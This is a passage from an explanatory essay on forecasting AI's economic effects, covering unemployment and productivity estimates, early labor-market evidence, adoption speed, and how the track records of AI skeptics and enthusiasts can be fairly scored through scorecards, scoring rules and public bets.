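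The unemployment figure will be easy to check, but Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, which makes the forecast harder to score. His claim about entry-level jobs is vaguer because he didn't define them. It could also come true without many layoffs. If people usually spend two years in a junior post before moving up, a firm that stops hiring juniors will have half as many after a year. Low layoffs in 2026 are therefore only weak evidence against this part of his forecast.

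### Two estimates of growth, 23 times apart

Economists disagree even more widely about how much richer AI will make people. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

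Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Research suggested that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Another study had found that automating such tasks would be profitable within ten years in 23% of cases, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs by 27% on the tasks it was used for. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so the saving on the total cost of those tasks was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

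In a June 2024 report, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would automate 25% of tasks and expected a 9% productivity gain within a decade. The table puts Goldman's numbers into Acemoglu's formula. The last two rows show the savings that would be needed to reach Goldman's totals.

| Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
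| 25% (Goldman) | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 36% | 9% (Goldman, ten years) |
| 25% | 60% | 15% (Goldman, eventual) |

The share of tasks accounts for a factor of more than five in the gap between Goldman's and Acemoglu's estimates. Most of the rest comes from what each estimate includes. Goldman counts the output of displaced workers who move to other jobs and of people doing new tasks that AI creates, while Acemoglu's calculation is mainly about doing existing tasks more cheaply. Goldman's high growth forecast therefore depends partly on an optimistic forecast for jobs, because much of the extra output disappears if displaced workers don't find other work.

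Acemoglu's inputs now seem to understate what AI can do. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with the tools of 2022 and 2023. They may still be reasonable guesses about adoption, which his ten-year figure depends on.

Other estimates lie between these two and far beyond them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

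### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy given everything they believed about AI, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios were much like those in LEAP's first survey. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

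| Measure | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployed share of the labor force | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| White-collar share of the labor force | 20% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 20% |

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. They gave rapid progress alone a 14% chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, they most often explained their modest economic forecasts by pointing to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

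Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how good AI will get. The economists' median forecast of labor force participation in 2030 is 2.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. But the middle 80% of their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from about 53% to 64%. Knowing exactly how fast AI would improve would therefore leave most of the economists' uncertainty in place.

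The unemployment rate can stay low while AI puts many people out of work, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. This accounts for part of the gap between the economists' 6% unemployment under rapid AI progress and Amodei's 10–20%. If everyone who leaves the labor force because of that progress were counted, the economists' 2030 figure would be about 9%, close to the bottom of Amodei's range.

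Forecasters outside economics broadly agree with economists about the next few years but are gloomier about the years after that. The median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are for total US employment to be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. Expectations of AI's overall importance are also rising. In spring 2026, 53% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, a category that includes electricity, up from 38% of the same people nine months earlier.

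### What has happened so far

Forecasts of unemployment for the end of 2026 were too high. *From AI bubble fears to the job market’s ‘Great Freeze’* (My Valley Jobs Today) reports a survey in which 79% of economists expected unemployment to rise during the year, and the average forecast for December was 4.5%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a November rate of 4.0%.

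The unemployment rate fell partly for a bad reason: the labor force shrank by a million people in a year. If they had all kept looking for work and found none, the rate would have been about 4.6%, almost what the economists predicted. Many had probably retired or left the country, so the right figure to compare with the prediction is somewhere between the reported rate and 4.6%. One analyst Rainey quotes called the same report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

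PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The forecast was off by 96,000 jobs, even though it covered a single month that had almost ended. The sampling error in the monthly figure is more than 100,000 jobs in either direction, so an effect of AI would have to be large, or last for many months, before anyone could see it in totals like these.

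Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so these are about 0.3% of the total. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts them. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or give another reason for cuts that AI made possible. The count also leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill.

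*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 208,000 layoffs with 319,000 construction jobs that Goldman attributes to building data centers. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because the first adds up layoffs over more than three years, and many of those people have since found other work. Few laid-off graphic designers have probably taken the construction jobs, most of which will end once the data centers are built.

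The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns young people. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other occupations since generative AI became widespread. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of this research, gives their later figure of 16%. Faisal reports that the decline had reached about 19% by August 2026.

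Employment can fall in relative terms without anyone losing a job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In national survey data, this gives a relative decline of roughly 12–13%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. For example, suppose that number stays at 100 while the number of young people in other jobs grows from 100 to 104, a gap of −4. Among older workers, the number in exposed jobs grows from 100 to 110 and the number in other jobs from 100 to 101, a gap of +9. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives −13, mostly because more older workers are employed in exposed jobs.

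That pattern still fits the idea that AI replaces junior workers and helps senior ones, but it also fits other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and tech companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. If AI were the cause, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found this in the United States. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but the decline had no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

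Most studies of the whole labor market find no clear effect from AI. Yale's Budget Lab looked again in October 2026 and found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Young people in occupations exposed to AI are probably doing worse than they otherwise would, but it is quite uncertain how much of this is due to AI.

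Few forecasters expect the junior share of hiring at large tech companies to recover. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest tech companies in both 2019 and 2023, but about 7% by late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert expects the share to be 7.8% in 2040.

### Waiting for a recession

Goldman's economists think the main job losses are still to come. Joseph Briggs estimated in October that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3%. In August 2025 he had estimated displacement at 6–7%, with a range of 3–14%, using the same assumption about productivity. In June he had described the 9% as people who would be "reallocated to new positions".

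Nine percent is about 15 million people. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year, less than US employers lay off in an ordinary month. The job losses would be much more serious if most of them came within a year or two, and Briggs found that automation has tended to displace workers in short bursts like that. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose.

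This theory would explain why few workers have lost jobs to AI so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year. But a forecast that AI will take jobs in a recession is hard to refute, because it can always be postponed to the next one, and recessions destroy jobs with or without AI. Briggs's pattern can still be tested, because it implies that employment in exposed occupations should fall further than in others during the next recession and stay down once the economy recovers.

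People have confused job losses from technology with job losses from recession before. In 1978 the BBC documentary *Now the Chips Are Down* warned that microchips would cost millions of jobs. British unemployment passed three million in early 1982, but most economists blame the deep recession of those years. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) compares the documentary's warning with today's fears about AI and reports that US economists polled in May were rather unsure what to expect.

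Losing a job in a recession also does more lasting damage, and there are already signs of such damage. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the bank's report that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job and that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest. If this is right, studies that look only at people in their early twenties miss part of the effect.

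### Does organizational change set the pace?

While unemployment was falling, AI became far better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

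Someone has to check which projects AI got right, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that it can replace 41.3% of freelancers. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, and running an AI agent and checking its work costs $120. If the work isn't good enough, the client still has to pay the professional. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs $705 on average, which is more than hiring the professional directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $472, a saving of 21%. The client breaks even at a success rate of 20%. At these made-up prices, AI went from not worth trying to clearly worth trying in 13 months, though clients may take much longer to notice.

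Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this last kind of delay is the important one. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, and adopting them, which happens only as fast as people and organizations can change. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings and staff around the flow of work.

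In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This version is harder to refute with high benchmark scores because it already accepts them.

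Sarma and colleagues describe the counterargument that more capable AI could remove these obstacles by adapting to each organization, learning on the job and solving the problems of its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might be able to redesign the workplace around itself, and competition would push firms to let it.

A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Sarma and colleagues cite, can support predictions of either slow or fast adoption. Consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on a task outside them. Firms therefore needed time to learn where they could trust it. But a better model makes fewer such mistakes, so firms have less to learn.

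The lack of a visible effect on national productivity doesn't settle the question either. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on training and reorganization, which statisticians don't count as output. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Early in a J-curve, productivity data look much the same as they would if AI weren't very useful.

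The reply works better for some obstacles than for others. Better AI could shorten staff training, connect old software systems and reduce the need for checking. But it can't change medical licensing rules, and hospitals will still want to know who is liable when a diagnosis is wrong. Unions and voters may resist AI more strongly as it improves. New companies can avoid reorganization by starting with AI and few employees, so an industry could change quickly even if its existing firms change slowly.

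AI will probably change some occupations much faster than others. The software company that told its engineers to double their output saw them do it within a year, so organizations can change quickly where the law allows it and managers insist. Radiology, by contrast, has had ten years to change, and the number of radiologists has grown.

### When people act on a forecast

A forecast about jobs can change who trains for them. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong et al., 2019) reports a survey taken after Hinton's remarks. One in six students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI would keep them from considering it. If everyone had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would now have fewer radiologists than they need.

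Some forecasts help cause what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore said that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Forecasts about jobs could work the same way if managers stop hiring junior staff because they expect AI to replace them. The forecast would then appear correct even though employment fell before AI could do the work.

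Computer science may be the next case. Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026 and by 18% over two years, while total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Graduate enrollment in the field fell by 27% over two years. Business Standard (2026) reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures under the headline *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*.

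That headline gives the cause with more certainty than the data support. Students may be responding to forecasts like Amodei's, or to the present job market, where they see friends who can't find work. That market may be weak for reasons other than AI. Graduate programs also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers change with visa policy. Enrollment counts alone can't separate these causes, but a survey asking students why they chose another subject could help.

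Most students who started college in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, so what they chose to study can't explain weak junior hiring now, but it could easily upset forecasts for 2030. Suppose someone predicts 80 programming jobs for every 100 new graduates, which would leave 20% of the graduates without one. If 18% of students hear this and study something else, 82 graduates will compete for the 80 jobs and only about 2% will miss out. The forecaster will seem badly wrong despite having predicted the number of jobs exactly.

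Governments can have the same effect. Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists called for urgent policies to prepare workers for AI. If governments follow this advice and it works, some of the expected harm won't happen. A forecaster can guard against this by making the forecast conditional, for example by predicting that a fifth of graduates will fail to find programming work if as many graduate as in 2025. But if enrollment keeps falling, the condition won't be met and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

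## Are skeptics and enthusiasts held to the same standard?

Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Amodei's about office jobs both had deadlines, so critics knew when to check them. Few people check the predictions of those who said at the time that AI would change little. Some enthusiasts think this means skeptics aren't held accountable when they are wrong. Skeptics reply that someone who predicts a revolution should provide more evidence than someone who doesn't.

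### The burden of proof

One reason to hold enthusiasts to a higher standard is that most predicted revolutions don't happen. Another is that many of the people predicting an AI revolution work for companies that benefit when investors believe them. AI researchers have also been badly overconfident before, as Simon was in 1965.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took these arguments seriously in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He suggested that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look very unlikely. If someone says their startup will be the next Google, the comparison is with the huge number of startups that never came close. That comparison gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from it to the probability claimed.

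The burden of proof depends heavily on the starting probability. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. He started from about 1 in 1,000, since there are many centuries to choose from. Justifying his estimate would take evidence about 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He also gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate scientific research by 2060. Davidson's method, which ignores how capable AI is, gives a 13% chance of AGI by then. Getting from 13% to 50% takes evidence only about seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

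Karnofsky thinks people exaggerate the history of AI hype. He cites a review which found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling narrow "expert systems". But he thinks economic history gives a good reason to doubt forecasts of a transformation before 2036, because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries.

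Karnofsky also thinks skeptics need to argue for their position. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he wrote that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving later than 2100 were close to nonexistent.

A fairer rule might be to put the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break from the current trend. Someone who predicts 20% unemployment by 2030 would need strong evidence, because unemployment has been low and stable, and so would someone who predicts that AI's test scores, which have been rising fast, will stop rising.

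One skeptic in the online debate *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) objected that a trend is no evidence about the future until someone explains what causes it. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. At that rate, it would reach $2.7 quadrillion in six more years, about 24 times the world's current annual output. An opponent answered that nobody needs to extrapolate that far, because revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion that was still growing strongly would already be fairly good evidence of AGI.

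The skeptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. Todd puts it at around $65 billion in September, so the skeptic would lose the first bet only if revenue nearly doubled in under four months. Asking for a causal explanation is reasonable when a forecast is long-range, but Farmer and Lafond's trend lines gave useful forecasts over ten years without one.

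### A rock that is almost always right

Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how a skeptic can build an excellent record without knowing anything. A security guard decides that every noise is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. A futurist dismisses every new technology and ends up with the best Brier score in his field. Alexander says people could replace the futurist with a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting".

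In another of his stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes advisers who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say that it isn't erupting. Someone who always says this has a 96% chance of getting through a 40-year career without a mistake. Eventually all her advisers say it regardless of the evidence, and their agreement makes her more confident although it gives her no new evidence.

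Whether the futurist gets the best score depends on the numbers. Suppose an event happens in year five, and three forecasters each kept their probability for it unchanged from year to year.

| Forecaster | Probability each year | Mean Brier score, four years | Mean Brier score, five years | Total log score, four years | Total log score, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.19 | −0.08 | −3.99 |
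| Enthusiast | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.77 | −3.47 |
| Moderate | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.89 | −2.50 |

Until the event happens, the skeptic is far ahead on both measures. After it happens, the skeptic still beats the enthusiast on the Brier score, because a single miss adds at most 1 to the total before averaging. The enthusiast beats the skeptic on the log score, which penalizes confident errors more. Which of them did better therefore depends on the scoring rule, but the moderate does better than either.

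The example favors the moderate, because one event in five years matches a 20% forecast. If the event had happened a year later, the skeptic would have beaten the enthusiast on both measures. If it had taken ten years, the skeptic would have had the best Brier score, slightly better than the moderate's, but the moderate would still have had the best log score. A forecaster who gave the event no chance would have a Brier score of 0.20 over the five years, better than the enthusiast's, but an infinitely bad log score.

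In *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz accepts that a rock will do for someone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. But he points out that the story about the guard assumes the guard's job is to detect robbers. A guard who never looks up may still deter them. Similarly, a skeptic who dismisses every claim could be useful by making companies defend theirs, even though he will also dismiss the one that turns out to be true.

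### One forecast in five

Scorecards of real forecasts also reach different conclusions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, records prominent public predictions about AI. By September 4, 2026, it had listed 11 and settled five. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd, by contrast, concluded seven weeks later that almost everyone had expected too little of AI.

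Both can be right, because Todd compares typical forecasts with outcomes, while the ledger records whether bold claims came true by their deadlines. If 100 people forecast a benchmark score, each choosing a different whole number from 1 to 100, and the result is 80, then 79 of them guessed too low. But a ledger of only the five highest forecasts would show five misses.

The ledger and Todd's list also cover different subjects. Three of the ledger's four failures are about adoption or impact, and its one success is about capability. Todd's list is mostly benchmark scores and revenue. The ledger also has no grade for a forecast that comes true late, as Amodei's did for Anthropic's own code.

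Some of the ledger's grades are questionable. Its grade for Hinton's forecast is based on the number of radiologists, which doesn't show how well AI reads scans.

The successful forecast comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2022 post about the bet, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and quoted Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 16%. Yudkowsky deserves a better score than Christiano, but it is strange to say his prediction came true when he may have thought gold was unlikely.

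Five settled forecasts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, because one success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The only skeptical claim among the 11, AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, is still pending. The ledger therefore can't show whether skeptics are more accurate than enthusiasts.

State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) provides a larger record. It grades 59 forecasts that the annual industry review made from 2018 to 2024, and counts 31 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. That is a success rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for the partly right forecasts. Because the review graded its own forecasts, a stricter grader might get a lower figure. *Predictions* also notes that forecasting nothing unusual would have scored well but told readers nothing.

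### Reading both sides closely

Graders often drop a forecast's hedges. In April 2024, Musk introduced his prediction with "my guess" and said "probably". Altman wrote that people "may see" the first AI agents join the workforce in 2025. The ledger's headlines leave out these hedges. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, and if it meant 95%, it is 0.90, but nobody knows what probability he meant. A speaker who only says "may" gets credit if the event happens and can't be marked wrong if it doesn't.

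Skeptics hedge in the same way. On November 5, 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, ran a headline in his newsletter *Marcus on AI* saying that the AI bubble "may finally have popped". In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused a large Microsoft outage. Microsoft said that AI was not the cause, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026). Neither of Marcus's statements was strictly a prediction, so they can't count as failures and shouldn't count in his favor if something similar happens later.

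Some of Marcus's forecasts were much clearer. In 2023 he warned that OpenAI would lose its lead, that no company would have much of a technical advantage, that prices would fall and that profits would be hard to find. These forecasts have held up fairly well. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make fast progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of significant open problems by October 2026.

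Ambiguous wording also makes Marcus's overall record hard to score. He gave himself seven out of seven for his predictions about 2024, but a critic he asked to check them gave him 3.25. One prediction, "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)", can be read in two ways. Marcus counted it as correct because OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but the critic thought the new reasoning models were a massive advance whatever OpenAI called them.

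*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) describes a much larger exercise, in which AI models extracted 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter and graded them. The claims he got right were most often specific technical criticisms. Many of these are about AI's current flaws, so they are only indirect evidence of how well he predicts AI's future.

Ed Zitron, another well-known skeptic, has a worse record. The programmer Dan Luu examined it in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year and 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said Google should fire its chief executive for forecasting that its Gemini app would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, but the app reached 750 million.

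Luu checked what Zitron had actually said. A Reddit user had claimed that Zitron wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within two years. But Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out because it was almost bound to come true.

Luu's review has its own weaknesses, which he mostly acknowledges. He asked ChatGPT to suggest the predictions, so they aren't a random sample. He also treats Zitron's insults as a sign of near certainty. That is plausible, but he is still guessing at Zitron's probabilities, as anyone scoring Musk's "probably" has to guess at Musk's. Luu has been just as hard on enthusiasts. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% were.

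### What people were willing to bet

Both sides of a bet must agree on its wording. Marcus disputed Musk's 2024 prediction in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an open letter in which he and an investor offered to bet that amount. According to the ledger, they would have won.

At the end of that year, Marcus did make a bet, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, so Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of those. The other seven include following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide who wins.

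If Brundage loses his bet with Marcus, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, while Marcus owes only $2,000 if he loses. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even at those odds, and Marcus could accept them while thinking that Brundage would probably win. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Readers can't infer much about Brundage's beliefs either, because both men promised to donate the money whoever wins, and the result only decides who picks the charity. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

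Marcus had earlier offered easier terms. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk's suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks that Marcus had proposed. Forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance of that happening before 2030 at 96%. If they are right, Musk could have won the 2022 bet and lost the 2024 one, so neither man should be judged by a single bet.

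*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Karnofsky and the economist Bryan Caplan that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year is at least four times, or at most half, what it was in 2024. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. He believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period, so he is betting against the base rate. He has agreed to let Caplan decide who won.

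The bet shows why skeptics' forecasts take longer to check. If output quadrupled by 2035, Karnofsky would win early, but Caplan can't win until 2044 is over.

A skeptic can also define "normal" so broadly that it includes drastic economic change. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay basically normal until February 14, 2029. *zeshen's shortform* lists the terms, which allow unemployment as high as 18% and a GDP fall of 30% or rise of 35%. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment could therefore come true without deBoer losing on that condition.

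However, deBoer has to be right on every condition to win, and one is that no occupational category loses half its jobs. zeshen, who sides with him on the others, thinks this one could fail because some categories are small. Traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance of winning that month. If he lost because one small occupation shrank, he would have little reason to change his mind about AI.

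*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a bet between Remmelt, who gave about a 25% chance of a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), who gave about 4%. They defined a crash by the revenue of three companies. One trigger is Nvidia's data-center revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter. A fall in share prices like the one in November 2026 doesn't count, even though many people would call it a crash.

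### Who gains from exaggeration

AI executives can raise more money and hire better people if others believe their products will change the world. Skeptics can gain from strong claims too. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes a Wired profile reporting that Zitron runs a public relations firm, has more than 80,000 newsletter subscribers and hosts a podcast that has reached Spotify's top 20 for technology. Zitron told the magazine that his firm had not lost any business because of his attacks on the AI industry.

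Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that people build a following by taking strong, unqualified positions. He says the attention then encourages them to become more extreme, until changing their minds would mean giving up what they are known for. But writers don't have to be extreme to build a following. Luu guesses that Simon Willison, who writes about AI in a measured way, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does.

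Having an incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, so anyone who ignored them would have missed some of the better forecasts.

A statement gives listeners no evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. This applies equally to an executive who would announce that AGI is near in any case and to a critic who would call every new model a disappointment. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that its code statistics overstate its engineers' productivity, and Luu notes that Zitron admitted in mid-2026 that AI had improved in limited ways.

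### Shifting criteria

People on both sides change what they are predicting. The AI Futures Project has moved its main forecast from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, and then to a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean by AI "timelines", from the first system with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. Someone who doesn't specify which one can later choose whichever fits.

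After some of his deadlines had passed, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron then made fewer dated claims and more untestable ones. Marcus's terms also got harder. His offer to Musk required AI to complete three out of five tasks, while his later bet with Brundage required eight out of ten, including a prize-caliber work. But Brundage accepted the new terms, and both men agreed that meeting them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

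Critics can also change a forecast when they restate it. A forecast on Astral Codex Ten gives AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A reader responded by asking for a bet on whether employment in those fields would fall by 5%. That bet would test AI's effect on employment, but the forecast was about its capability. deBoer, however, prefers economic statistics because he thinks vague terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", a complaint Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*.

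Changing a criterion can be reasonable, for example when AI passes a test without gaining the ability the test was supposed to measure. But skeptics and enthusiasts should report the result on the old criterion before they introduce a new one, as the AI Futures Project does when it grades *AI 2027*.

Mowshowitz writes that what matters is what happens next, not past failures. He was urging people to prepare for 2027 even if they had been slow to notice how fast AI was improving, and that is sensible advice. But as a general rule, ignoring past failures would be too generous to everyone, because past forecasts are among the best evidence of whose next forecast deserves attention.

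### Critics who believe the advertising

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and condemns their supposed consequences. For example, an executive might say that an AI system can persuade anyone of anything, and a critic might warn that it will therefore destroy democracy. Both statements assume that the system works as advertised, which neither person may have checked. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate spread partly in this way, among people worried about automation.

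A technology doesn't have to be impressive to do harm. A manager can replace staff with a chatbot that does the work badly, and a crude fake video can ruin someone's reputation. A critic can therefore say without contradiction that AI is overrated and that it is hurting people. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists disinformation, surveillance, scams and a wave of hacking as harms of AI, but says that its effects on employment have been more modest than some people expected. He evidently doesn't accept every alarming claim just because it would support his case.

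The claim that AI is useless is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will enable many successful cyberattacks, since those attacks would require AI to be good at something. A critic who makes both claims should explain which abilities are real. An enthusiast who says AI is powerful enough to cure diseases but too weak to be dangerous has the same problem.

### Four tests for any forecast

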